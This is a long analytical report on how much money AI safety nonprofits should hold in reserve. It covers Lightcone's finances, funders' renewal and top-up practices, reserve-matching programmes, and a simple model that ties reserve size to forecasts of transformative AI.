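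By the critic's arithmetic, saving $900,000 a year in 2023 and 2024 would have given Lightcone $1.8M, slightly more than the FTX settlement. A less drastic cut, to two developers instead of four, might have saved $400,000 a year. Whether that would have damaged LessWrong is a matter of judgement. A grantmaker who used to evaluate Lightcone for Open Philanthropy guessed that extra money for the site reached diminishing returns faster than at many other grantees, though he was relatively uncertain and still thought well of it.

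Lighthaven is easier to criticize, because Lightcone chose to take on the loan. Donors covered a shortfall of $0.8M on the campus for 2024 and $0.4M for 2025. If the third of core staff time not spent on LessWrong all went to Lighthaven, that would add about $0.5M a year. On that assumption, the campus cost donors around $2.2M over two years, about as much as the FTX settlement and legal fees combined. Lightcone could have avoided the campus costs by not buying a hotel, while nobody could have foreseen most of the FTX costs in early 2022. Lightcone replies that Lighthaven costs less in total than the office space it used to provide researchers, and that the campus would roughly break even if it won the property tax exemption it has applied for, worth about $300,000 a year.

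The interest goes to a company owned by Tallinn, Lightcone's biggest backer, and one critic objected that donors who give to save LessWrong are therefore partly repaying him. Other donors have little say in this, because Lightcone doesn't accept gifts for one project only. Habryka argues that a gift marked for LessWrong would change nothing unless such gifts exceeded what Lightcone already planned to spend on it. Several donors still asked Lightcone to separate the projects, some because they valued only the website and others because they valued only the campus. If Lightcone split in two, each half could hold a reserve suited to its risks, and a bad year for conferences would no longer threaten the site where alignment researchers publish. But the halves could no longer share staff, which Habryka considers one of Lightcone's main strengths.

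In late 2024, Habryka estimated that Lightcone could cut its spending by at most 20%, even if it dismissed its specialist engineers and a third of its core team, because $2M of the $3M it needed was interest. That cut would have extended the runway from $200,000 in reserves from 24 days to 30. The critics' case is therefore much stronger about 2022 than about 2024. Organisations need to decide fixed costs and reserves together, because one that commits to paying $1M a year in interest needs a larger reserve from the day it signs.

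Lightcone could also have charged more. In 2024 it set many of its prices by asking each client the most it would pay, estimating its own extra cost, and charging the midpoint. Clients valued their events at about twice the extra cost on average, so charging them the full value would have raised prices by up to a third. This would have added at most $600,000 to that year's $1.8M of revenue, enough to cover more than two months of spending. Lightcone bargained harder afterwards, but Habryka wasn't sure it ended up with more of the money, since clients resist a deal that leaves them no better off.

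## How funders weigh a grantee's runway

Many funders size a grant by estimating how much more money an organisation could use well over the next year or two, which they call its room for more funding. They subtract what the organisation already has, so each dollar it saves can reduce its grants by a dollar. Lightcone never saved enough for a funder to hold its savings against it, but charities with larger reserves do run that risk.

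None of the large alignment funders appears to have published a rule on how much a grantee should hold in reserve, so outsiders have to infer their practice from grant terms, a few write-ups and remarks by individual grantmakers. Most of the evidence concerns Coefficient Giving, by far the largest funder in the field. It was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, when it reorganised into 13 funds that several donors can pay into, according to Longterm Wiki. *AI safety funder bulletin* roughly estimates its 2025 giving to AI safety at $400M, out of about $550M from all the funders listed, and its 2026 giving at $1B out of about $1.8B, as other large donors arrive.

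### What a grant lets a charity keep

A charity with a restricted grant from Coefficient Giving must spend the money by the grant's termination date or formally commit it, for example in a signed contract. Otherwise it has to return what is left or get an extension. Charities don't have to return unused general support, the funder's term for unrestricted grants, so they can build reserves from it but not from project grants. They should still check their award letters, because Coefficient also tells grantees that most awards have a date by which they must spend or commit the money.

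Nonprofits can't get round this by saving overhead funding. Coefficient limits indirect costs, such as rent and accounting, to 10% of direct costs for universities and typically to 15% for other organisations. On a project with $1M of direct costs, a nonprofit would get at most $150,000 for overheads. If its real overheads were only $100,000, the spare $50,000 would cover six days of spending at the hypothetical charity with the $3M budget, and Coefficient might want it back.

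In its *Request for proposals* on AI governance, Open Philanthropy said it held unrestricted grants to a higher standard than project grants and expected an organisation's plans to resemble what it had already done well. It listed "a track record of maintaining up-to-date records and appropriate runway" as one sign of responsible management, but gave no number of months. The wording suggests that a very short runway would count against an applicant, and perhaps that a very long one would too. For general advice on cash management, Coefficient refers grantees to a post on the EA Forum and to their accountants.

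### How long grants last and how long renewals take

*Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant* (Levine, 2019) adapts Open Philanthropy's internal guidance for its programme officers. Levine wrote that long commitments help grantees plan, but that two or three years is often enough, because a few years is a long time for a small organisation, which may change direction or find new funders. He cited one exception, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a new policy research centre that got five years because it needed that commitment to recruit key people.

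The table adds more recent figures. The 2025 call's figures come from Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), FAR.AI's from Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building*, and those for Redwood and Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026).

| Grant or call | Amount | Length |
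|---|---|---|
| First grants under the AI governance call | Usually $200,000 to $2M a year | 1–2 years |
| Single projects under the 2025 technical safety call | $50,000 to $5M for most grants | 6 months to 2 years |
| FAR.AI, September 2025 | $28.7M | 3 years |
| Redwood, 2026 | Over $70M | 2 years |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | $68M | 3 years |

A multi-year grant greatly reduces the need for a reserve while it lasts, but it can leave the grantee more exposed when it ends. Redwood's grant is worth about $35M a year, twelve times what Redwood spent in 2024. If Redwood spent at that rate, the $6.5M it had at the end of 2024 would last a little over two months. FAR.AI's grant pays $9.6M a year, more than FAR.AI spent in 2024. FAR.AI announced more than $30M in commitments from several funders for 2025, and if the total was close to $30M, this grant made up about 95% of it. When the grant ends in 2028,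 most of FAR.AI's budget may depend on a single renewal.

Coefficient Giving opens a new investigation as a grant approaches its termination date, according to its *Grantmaking Process*. A typical investigation takes one to three months, and a complex or multi-year one takes four to six. Internal approval adds a week or two. In 2024 the median US nonprofit then waited 22 days for payment, and the median foreign one waited 40. Altogether, a US nonprofit would wait two to four months for a typical grant and five to seven months for a multi-year one. If the investigation started on the day the old grant ran out, a three-month reserve would cover the wait only in the quicker cases, and a six-month reserve might not cover a multi-year renewal.

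Coefficient has since sped up. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator, and in one case that Coefficient chose to publicise, it approved $10M for a new institute 12 days after the first conversation. The queue remains a problem, though. In May 2026 a Coefficient grantmaker explained in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* why good organisations can still have funding gaps. Some are waiting for a renewal or expansion that nobody has time to investigate. Others found new uses for money soon after their last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck every grantee every few months. Some are waiting for other funders so that they depend less on Coefficient, and others could use more money but not well enough to meet its standard for a grant.

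A reserve lets an organisation act on a new idea while it waits for a funder's decision, and it is the only protection if the funder declines.

### Open Philanthropy's grants to MIRI

Open Philanthropy's write-up of its $500,000 grant to MIRI in 2016 is the fullest public record of a funder considering an alignment group's savings. Open Philanthropy noted that MIRI had a budget of about $2M a year and $2.4M to $2.6M in reserve, enough for roughly 15 months. Soares had told the funder that he would stop putting extra time into fundraising if MIRI had two years of reserves and could operate on $3M to $4M a year. That implies a reserve of $6M to $8M, about three times what MIRI had.

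Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5M a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It decided against this because it had strong reservations about MIRI's research, which its advisers thought unlikely to help if transformative AI came within 20 years through deep learning. It settled on an amount that it thought would signal "substantial value" without endorsing MIRI enough to fill its whole funding gap. MIRI's reserve was not among Open Philanthropy's reasons for giving less, though a funder concerned only with runway could have argued that MIRI needed nothing because it already had more than a year of money. But Open Philanthropy's doubts about the research were so large that the case can't show how it would have treated the savings of a group it fully believed in.

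In the write-up, Open Philanthropy also gave MIRI something close to advance notice. It saw a strong chance of renewal after a year, but it planned a deeper reassessment after two and expected to stop within two or three years unless the case for the research improved. With that warning, an organisation can plan its reserve around when the funding might end. MIRI (2016) told its supporters that its growth plans still assumed other donors would give as much as they had the year before.

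| Year | Grant | Length | Average per year | How Open Philanthropy set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $0.50M | 1 year | $0.50M | To signal qualified support |
| 2017 | $3.75M | 3 years | $1.25M | To cover about half of MIRI's budget |
| 2019 | $2.65M | 2 years | $1.33M | By averaging a committee's votes |
| 2020 | $7.70M | 2 years | $3.85M | By averaging a committee's votes |

Open Philanthropy renewed its grant to MIRI early, in 2017, citing a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction by an outstanding machine learning researcher. It was also less worried that a large grant would look like an outsized endorsement, because by then it had made more grants in the area. It now aimed to pay about half of MIRI's annual budget.

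When a funder pays a fixed share of a charity's budget, the charity's savings don't reduce its grant. A funder that covers half of a $3M budget gives $1.5M whether the charity has saved nothing or a year's expenses. The charity also has to find other donors, which protects it if the funder leaves. GiveWell, the charity evaluator from which Open Philanthropy grew, applied a similar limit to itself. In 2015 it decided to ask Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for no more than 20% of the cost of its work on top charities and 50% of the cost of the Open Philanthropy Project (*Change in our fundraising policy for the Open Philanthropy Project*, 2015). Open Philanthropy later used a "fair share" for some grantees. It estimated how much donors with similar aims could give an organisation in total and paid in proportion to its own part of that total, often about two-thirds.

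For its largest grantees in effective altruism, Open Philanthropy then replaced one programme officer's judgement with that of a small committee of staff and outside advisers. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members discussed each organisation's room for more funding and voted on how to divide a set budget, after which the funder averaged the votes. Averaging would soften any penalty for holding reserves. If two of five members deducted a charity's $1M reserve from their figures and three ignored it, the grant would fall by $400,000. The funder published the amounts it gave MIRI in 2019 and 2020 but not the members' reasoning, so outsiders can't tell whether MIRI's reserve affected the amounts. It ended the committee in February 2022. Open Philanthropy's write-up of a $10.7M grant to Redwood that year gave little beyond the amount, purpose and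 18-month term.

### Why saving can cost a charity its grant

Suppose a funder tops every grantee up to 18 months of expenses. Two alignment groups each spend $3M a year, so each needs $4.5M. One has spent everything it ever raised, and the funder gives it $4.5M. The other saved $1M over several years by spending less on research, and the funder gives it $3.5M. Both now have $4.5M, but the second group did $1M less research and its grant was smaller by the same amount.

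Other ways of setting the grant treat the saver differently.

| Funder's rule | Grant to the group with no savings | Grant to the group with $1M | Effect of having saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top up to 18 months | $4.5M | $3.5M | −$1.0M |
| Average five votes, two of which deduct savings | $4.5M | $4.1M | −$0.4M |
| Top up to 18 months, ignoring the first six months of savings | $4.5M | $4.5M | None |
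| Pay half of one year's budget | $1.5M | $1.5M | None |

Funders can reasonably defend topping up. If they are sure to renew, a lab that has saved doesn't need its reserve, and the $1M they withhold from it could pay for four months of work at another lab. Levine's guidance has programme officers ask, "Why can't this person do the project they're pitching with money they already have?" He was mostly worried about well-funded organisations that pitch an appealing project they would do anyway, so that the grant really pays for something else. The question is fair for a university with a large endowment, but asking it of a lab with nine months of runway amounts to asking the lab to spend its reserves.

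This defence depends on the money having a better use elsewhere. That was less clear than usual in 2026, because Coefficient was short of staff rather than money. Its grantmaker wrote that hiring one fewer person usually left millions of dollars unspent for another year. If a funder in that position withholds $1M from a careful lab, the money may stay in the funder's account instead of going to another lab. In the careful lab's account, it would at least protect a team.

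Topping up also changes how grantees behave. A group that expects the funder to deduct its reserves from the next grant has a reason to hire or buy equipment shortly before a renewal, and no reason to build reserves unless it thinks the funder might leave. After a few rounds, the funder has grantees that can't survive without it. The funder may then find it hard to drop even the weak ones, since they would close.

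It is unclear how often alignment funders deduct a grantee's savings when deciding how much to give. In one clear example, Larks regularly gave less weight to appeals from groups that wanted much more than 18 months of reserves. But Moskovitz gave MIRI $10M after it had already reached its two-year target. Coefficient has also encouraged its strongest grantees to ask for bigger budgets, and Levine described grantees who had never thought about what they would do with twice the money until they were asked.

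### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

SFF uses a more formal method, called the S-process, to decide how much is enough. For each round, it hires recommenders, who each draw a curve for every applicant showing how much good each further dollar would do. The curve drops to zero where the recommender thinks extra money would be useless. A program then allocates each recommender's share of the budget in small steps, always to the applicant whose next dollar is worth most on that recommender's curves. The funders use the results to decide what to give.

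The same two groups show how savings enter into it. Let a recommender value the next dollar to a group that has *x* dollars at

v(x) = a × (1 − x / $4.5M)

where *a* is the value of the first dollar, so that a group with 18 months of money gets no more. Take *a* = 1 for both, and suppose the recommender's budget runs out when the best remaining dollar is worth 0.5. Each group reaches that point when it has $2.25M. The one without savings gets $2.25M and the saver gets $1.25M, so the saver again loses its full $1M.

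The curve lets a recommender reward good management, though. If the recommender took the savings as a sign of a well-run organisation and rated the saver 20% higher (*a* = 1.2), the saver would stop at $2.625M and get $1.625M, recovering $375,000 of what it lost. A recommender who doesn't look at bank balances won't penalise savings. One person who has served as an SFF recommender wrote, in reply to the Coefficient grantmaker, that recommenders investigate for a month or two and rely on common-sense judgements, such as that a group seems "good and underfunded". Recommenders may be less likely to see a charity as underfunded if it has two years of expenses in the bank.

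SFF also offers matching pledges, like those MIRI and Lightcone received in 2025. These pay out only when a charity raises new donations, so one that skips its December appeal because it has plenty saved would collect nothing, while one that is nearly out of money and appeals urgently could collect the full pledge. A match can also help a charity save if it keeps asking the public for money, and MIRI used its match to help rebuild its reserve.

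SFF's 2026 rounds closed between April and July, with recommendations due between September and November. An unsuccessful applicant may have to wait until the next year's round, so a group that relies on SFF needs more than a few months of cash. In 2025 SFF made 89 grants worth about $35M. The average grant, roughly $390,000, would cover six or seven weeks of spending at an organisation with a $3M annual budget.

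Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Habryka announced in 2026, uses the S-process but plans four rounds a year. Its first applications were due on 23 August, with recommendations on 23 October. If it keeps to that schedule, a group that just misses a deadline would wait about five months for a decision. Its initial money comes from Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund, among others, so it speeds up decisions more than it adds new sources of funding.

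### Smaller funds and individual donors

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) could do little for a lab's runway. It focused on grants of $5,000 to $200,000 for individuals, independent researchers and new projects, and a charity spending $3M a year would use up even the largest of these in less than a month. The fund also had little money itself. *EA Funds organisational update*, from the organisation that ran the LTFF, projected that the fund would have about $720,000 over the following six months. Open Philanthropy had provided a substantial part of the fund's budget and paid for all of EA Funds' operations, so a researcher with grants from both Open Philanthropy and the LTFF was less diversified than they appeared.

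In 2026, one of the LTFF's managers explained in *Closing the LTFF* why they were moving on from it. The fund is spending down its remaining money while EA Funds starts a new AI fund. People who live on a series of small grants therefore face a delay or a new application to a fund with no record of past decisions, and most of them have no organisational reserve to cover the gap.

Manifund, a platform where donors and applicants discuss grants in public, is a faster option. It gives individual "regrantors" budgets to spend on their own judgement and can pay within days. *Regranting in 2026*, its appeal for the next programme, cites a $143,000 grant that four regrantors made in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, an alignment organisation that received $160M from Coefficient. Manifund picked that example because it turned out well, but it does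 show that quick money is useful for starting a group or covering a short gap. Manifund gave about $6M across 234 grants in 2025, far too little to replace a main funder.

Funders' public reasoning also shows that they disagree about what room for more funding means. The SFF recommender named five organisations, including METR, that could each use another $10M and asked why Coefficient hadn't given it to them. The grantmaker declined to discuss particular groups, but replied that some organisations could use more money productively and still not meet Coefficient's standard. Both could be right about the same organisation, because the recommender was asking whether the money would do any good, while Coefficient asks whether it would do more good than its next-best use.

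### When a funder leaves

A decision by Good Ventures, which supplies most of Coefficient's money, shows why a charity might want savings even if holding them means losing some grants. In June 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas, which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It had already told the grantees immediately affected. Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, passed on the news that month in *An update from Good Ventures* (Berger, 2024) and apologised to those grantees for the "negative surprise".

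A change of five per cent in a funder's spending is small for the funder but can be most of a grantee's budget. Rethink Priorities, a research group, lost support for its work on farmed invertebrates and wild animals, according to an answer in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*. Another foundation, The Navigation Fund, agreed to support the insect welfare work through 2026, but the other projects on invertebrates and wild animals still had no secure funding some months after the shift was announced. The answer also attributes, more tentatively, a significant loss of funding for digital sentience research to the shift. Rethink Priorities had replaced some of that money, but only in the short term. Any notice or exit funding it received wasn't enough to bridge the gap.

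Lightcone lost its Open Philanthropy funding through the same kind of limit, although it works on AI safety, a field that Good Ventures wasn't leaving. A group therefore can't assume its funding is safe because its funder still supports its field. Good Ventures later changed its mind about some of this, and by October 2025 it was open to funding work on digital minds again. A team in that area would have needed about 16 months of money to last from the withdrawal to the reversal, and couldn't have known that the reversal would come.

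Exit grants can ease such a departure. In March 2022, Good Ventures recorded a $500,000 "Exit Grant" to the Center for Popular Democracy, an advocacy group in its macroeconomic policy programme. An exit grant works like a reserve that the funder provides when its support ends, so the grantee avoids the penalty for holding savings beforehand. But the grantee can't plan on one, and a funder that has run out of money can't pay it.

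In November 2022, after FTX collapsed and Meta's share price fell, Coefficient paused its grants for protecting humanity's long-term future, including those for AI safety. According to Longterm Wiki, it then ranked nearly all its grants from the previous 18 months to reset its standard, and resumed funding with a higher one. A group whose renewal came up that winter faced a delay and a stricter test while FTX's grantees were also looking for new money. No top-up rule would have protected it, because the funder it relied on for top-ups had paused its grants.

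### Funders that pay for reserves

The Kendeda Fund matched the reserves its grantees set aside. A charity with a $3M budget that saved the required 12.5%, or $375,000, would receive another $375,000, whereas under a top-up rule the same saving would reduce its grants by $375,000.

Kendeda invited 37 long-standing grantees to a reserve-matching program, mostly groups with budgets under $5M and less than six months of reserves. Only 17 had any reserve. The fund expected about half to take part, but 34 qualified. Of these, 29 claimed the whole match, three claimed more than 80%, and two couldn't claim anything because of leadership changes and trouble raising money. The 32 successful groups ended up with $13.2M in reserves, an average of about $410,000 each, and half of the total came from Kendeda.

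Some of the success was luck. The programme began in 2020, when the pandemic cancelled travel and meetings, and quite a few grantees had surpluses they could put towards the match. Kendeda Fund also chose groups it already considered financially stable. The account comes from the fund's own staff, with no comparison group and no record of how many grantees were still open years later. The account does show that charities will save when a funder rewards them for it. Boards had to approve a reserve policy first, and the fund offered each group up to $30,000 to improve its fundraising. Grantees valued this help for more than its effect on the reserve.

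A similar match for alignment labs would be cheap for their main funder. FAR.AI, ARC, METR and Redwood together spent about $24M in 2024, excluding the money ARC passed to METR. Three months of that is $6M, and a funder paying half would spend $3M, about 0.3% of what Coefficient expected to commit in 2026. Redwood's budget has since grown to $35M a year, so paying for half of three months would now cost $4.4M for Redwood alone.

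Raising the other half would be harder. Kendeda's grantees raised their share from board members and local donors, but a lab that gets nearly all its money from Coefficient and SFF has few people to ask. It could save from general support if the funder agreed not to subtract those savings from the next grant. That promise would cost the funder nothing up front and would remove the penalty on saving for the labs that most need a reserve, but the funder would have to make it before the lab starts to save.

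## A calculation of how much to hold when transformative AI may come soon

A research group that depends on a few funders should probably hold a little over a year of expenses if transformative AI is more than a decade away. If it is two or three years away, about three months is enough, or closer to nine if the group expects to lose funding often. These figures come from a simple model made for this report, not from published research. Most of its inputs are guesses, so it is better for showing which assumptions matter than for setting a target.

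### The rule

Suppose a group holds five months of expenses and is deciding whether to save a sixth. The extra month keeps the group open only if a funding gap ends in its sixth month. If the gap ends sooner, the group survives without the extra money, and if it lasts longer, the group closes anyway.

The yearly benefit of the m-th month of reserve is therefore the chance that a gap starts that year (p), times the chance that the gap ends in its m-th month (f(m)), times the months of work the group would lose by closing (K).

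The cost is that the money could have paid for work now. Waiting a year reduces the value of that work by a fraction d, for example because a government has already made the decision the group hoped to inform. There is also a yearly chance h that AI makes the unspent money useless. Savings earn a return r in the meantime. Holding one month's money for a year therefore costs d + h − r of a month's work, and the m-th month is worth holding while

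p × f(m) × K ≥ d + h − r

Assume that gaps last six months on average, and that a gap is as likely to end next month however long it has already lasted (an exponential distribution). Then

f(m) = e^(−(m−1)/6) − e^(−m/6)

so 15% of gaps end in their first month, 7% in the sixth and 1.5% in the fifteenth. Assume also that closing costs 24 months of work, about the time it might take to raise new money and then recruit and train a team. AI might have made some of that work useless anyway, so the loss has to be discounted by h:

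K = 12 × (1 − e^(−2h)) / h

This gives 22.8 months when h is 0.05 and 18 months when h is 0.30.

### Three worked cases

The cases below all use a 4% return on savings. An h of 0.05 means an even chance of transformative AI by about 2040, and an h of 0.30 means an even chance by early 2029.

| Case | p | d | h | Cost of holding a month (d + h − r) | Reserve worth holding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
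| Slow AI | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 15 months |
| Fast AI | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 3 months |
| Fast AI, shaky funding | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 9 months |

For the hypothetical charity that spends $250,000 a month, each extra month of reserves costs $15,000 a year to hold in the slow-AI case. The fifteenth month is worth about $17,000 a year in avoided closures and the sixteenth about $14,400, so the charity should stop at 15 months. In the fast-AI case, each extra month costs $90,000 a year to hold. The third month is worth about $99,000 a year and the fourth about $84,000, so the charity should stop at three.

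Most of the drop from 15 months to three comes from the increase in h. Raising d alone from 0.05 to 0.10 cuts the reserve to 12 months, while raising h alone from 0.05 to 0.30 cuts it to four.

The next table gives the yearly gain, in months of work, from holding a reserve rather than nothing. Choosing the wrong size loses much more work in some cases than in others.

| Reserve | Slow AI | Fast AI | Fast AI, shaky funding |
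|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.6 | 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 6 months | 2.5 | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| 12 months | 3.2 | −1.2 | 3.5 |
| 24 months | 3.0 | −5.1 | 0.2 |

With slow AI, the gains barely change between 12 and 24 months of reserves, and three months is much worse than either. A board that expects slow AI should therefore err on the side of saving too much. CLR's 12-month target does well with slow AI, and also with fast AI if funding is shaky. If AI is fast and funding is fairly steady, it is worse than no reserve. MIRI's two years would be close to the best choice with slow AI but would lose about five months of work a year with fast AI.

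### How the length of gaps changes the answer

The exponential assumption matters because it makes very short gaps the most common, which they aren't for grant renewals. A multi-year renewal from Coefficient Giving can leave a gap of five to seven months. If five, six and seven months are equally likely, the average gap is still six months, but three months of reserves is never enough to save the group.

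With gaps like these, the month-by-month test doesn't work, because the early months of a reserve are worthless on their own. The group has to compare all the work a reserve saves with all the work it gives up. In the fast-AI case, a seven-month reserve saves 3.6 months of work a year and gives up 2.5, so it is worth holding. Seven months is also the right size in the slow-AI case, since the group needs nothing beyond that. If d stays at 0.10, a seven-month reserve remains worthwhile until h reaches about 0.4, after which the best reserve is zero. A group whose only worry is a slow renewal can largely ignore AI timelines, and it could hold less if its funder started the renewal early.

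With steady funding, if the average gap lengthens to 12 months and gap lengths are still exponentially distributed, the slow-AI reserve rises from 15 months to 22, while the fast-AI reserve falls from three months to zero. When holding money is expensive, no affordable reserve has a high enough chance of outlasting a year-long gap, which a group might face if several large funders failed together.

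The rule can also show what assumptions would justify a group's reserve target. Soares puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 50%, which implies an h of at least 0.07 for MIRI. If d is 0.05 and funding gaps last six months, a two-year reserve would be too large even if MIRI lost funding every year. That reserve would make sense if gaps averaged a year and started about once every three years. MIRI may not believe anything so specific, and it has reasons for its target that the rule leaves out.

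### The chance of transformative AI, from forecasts

Forecasters rarely give a yearly chance. They usually give a median, the date by which they think an event is as likely as not to have happened. If the yearly chance stays constant, the probability that AI hasn't arrived after T years is e^(−hT), and setting this to one half gives

h = ln 2 / T

where ln 2 is about 0.69. A median seven years away therefore means an h of about 0.10.

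The main forecasts are about different events, as Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys experts and people with strong forecasting records, and its experts' median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is 2050. By Lee's account, AGI there means AI that outperforms a top-10% professional at 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts gave that date assuming that AGI arrives before 2100, so the h it implies is slightly too high.

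Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from the public, has a question on when someone will devise, test and announce the first general AI system. In late October 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters was 8 November 2030.

The fastest-moving forecast from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, is for "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which could automate all white-collar work. In November 2026 its forecasters gave this a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, according to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*. The midpoint of that range is 50%, which puts the median arrival date at about the end of 2027.

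The reserves in this table use a d of 0.05, the same return of 4%, and exponential gaps averaging six months.

| Forecast | Median | h | Reserve if p = 0.2 | Reserve if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | 2050 | 0.03 | 18 months | 23 months |
| Metaculus, June 2026 | February 2033 | 0.10 | 11 months | 17 months |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 | 0.17 | 8 months | 13 months |
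| AI Futures Project (Daniel Kokotajlo), August 2026 | November 2028 | 0.31 | 4 months | 9 months |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | About the end of 2027 | 0.6 | None | 4 months |

The August figure for Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, comes from a reader's comment on the project's update, because the project published its medians as charts. The ends of the November range, 35% and 65%, give an h of about 0.4 and 0.9. With an h of 0.6, even one month of reserves would be worth holding only if a group's yearly chance of a gap were above 28%.

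These inputs change quickly. Metaculus's median forecast for general AI moved more than two years earlier between June and October, which shortens the reserve by three months if p is 0.2. Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An Automated Coder is AI that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using. A board can't rebuild or spend a reserve every time forecasts change, so it should probably set its target from a range of forecasts and review it once a year.

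The forecasts at both ends of the table have problems. The biggest source for the AI Futures Project's November forecast was a METR report, which estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as in the past. According to thezvi, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company, but Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). The highest h in the table therefore depends on data that outsiders can't check.

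Some evidence also points to slower progress. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. At an 80% success rate, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete grew much more slowly from June to October than the *AI 2027* scenario predicted. Naam uses little or no Anthropic data, because Anthropic hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so people disagree partly because they are looking at different companies.

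Judging by recent forecasts, the experts' median of 2050 looks too late. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies slightly overestimated it. These short-range forecasts are weaker evidence about a date 24 years away, but they are a reason to use an h above 0.03. Metaculus's 0.17 is a reasonable central figure, though the true value could easily be half or twice that.

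### What the forecasts leave out

The rule concerns the moment when a charity's unspent money becomes useless, and none of these events is that moment. The closest milestone that thezvi lists is a "point of no return", after which human decisions can't change the outcome. That point could come well after AI automates office work, and alignment money might be especially valuable in between. If these events made savings useless only half the time, the AI Futures Project's h of 0.6 would fall to 0.3, and the reserve at a p of 0.2 would rise from nothing to four months.

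The AI Futures Project's forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down. The project said in August that it forecasts what happens if progress goes as fast as technically feasible. A board that expects governments or companies to slow development should use a lower h than those forecasts imply.

A constant yearly chance is only an approximation. Metaculus's forecasters give a 25% chance of a date before late March 2028 and a 25% chance of one after October 2036. Those figures imply a yearly chance of about 0.20 until March 2028, 0.15 from then until the median date, and 0.12 over the following six years. In August, one of the AI Futures Project's forecasters gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035, which implies a yearly chance of about 0.27 before 2030 and 0.14 after it. The early figure is the relevant one for a reserve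 that a group will hold over the next year or two, but using it changes the answer only slightly, from eight months to seven with Metaculus's forecast.

Suppose a board thinks h is equally likely to be 0.60 or 0.05. The average is 0.325, and the rule gives a reserve of about four months when p is 0.2. If two years pass without transformative AI, the board should put only a 25% chance on h being 0.60, and the reserve rises to nearly eight months. A group that had spent down its reserve because it expected transformative AI soon would have to start saving again just when that forecast had turned out wrong, and possibly when its funders had also spent most of their money.

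### Published models of saving and spending

Economists call saving against an uncertain income precautionary saving. They usually predict that people save more when their income is risky and less when they are impatient. Core and colleagues' results for charities fit the prediction about risky income. In the rule above, h acts like impatience. A charity with no stake in AI would have an h of zero and, with the slow-AI values for the other inputs, should hold 26 months of expenses.

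Most charities hold far less. To justify holding three months of reserves when h is zero, a charity would have to value work today at about twice the same work a year later, or expect a funding gap less than once in 200 years. Closing may well do less damage to an ordinary charity than to a specialised research team, which would explain some of the difference. But the size of the difference fits Calabrese's view that managers put too much weight on current spending. Irvin and Furneaux's targets depend only on how much revenue varies, so they would be the same whether transformative AI was two years away or 50.

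Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, modelled spending by a funder instead of a charity. They imagined one funder controlling all the money for reducing AI risk, who decides each year how much to spend on research and on influence over AI developers. In its simplest form, with research only, the model has three equations:

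M′(t) = r·M(t) − x(t)

R′(t) = x(t)^η

U = ∫ p(t) × 1 / (1 + e^(−l(R(t) − R₀))) dt

M is the funder's money, which earns interest at rate r and falls with spending x. R is the stock of research, and η is less than one because doubling a year's spending doesn't double the research. The funder chooses x to maximise U, the probability that AGI goes well. In this model p(t) is the probability that AGI arrives at time t, not the chance of a funding gap. The fraction is an S-shaped curve, so success is unlikely until research nears a threshold R₀, and then the chance rises steeply at a rate set by l.

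Cook and Corlouer concluded that funders should spend between 5% and 35% of their capital a year, and estimated that funders were spending at most 3%. If making AGI safe was moderately difficult, the best annual rate for the 2020s was about 30% with a median AGI arrival date of 2030, 12% with 2040 and 10% with 2050. The 35% rate assumed a median of 2030 and that making AGI safe was very difficult.

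A funder spending at those rates has a much longer reserve than a charity with 12 months of expenses. If it spends 35% of its capital a year, it holds almost three years of spending, and if it spends 10%, it holds ten. The fast-AI charity holds three months. This gap is mostly due to diminishing returns. Cook and Corlouer guessed that doubling a year's research spending would multiply the growth of research by only 1.23, so a funder who spends everything at once wastes most of it. A charity could use an extra month of money to hire perhaps two more researchers, who would do about as much good as the last two it hired.

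The funder also earns more on its savings. Cook and Corlouer assumed a 20% return that falls towards 8.5% over time, because they counted new donors joining the movement as part of the return. If a charity in the slow-AI case could earn 10%, it would lose nothing by holding money, and under the rule it would never stop saving.

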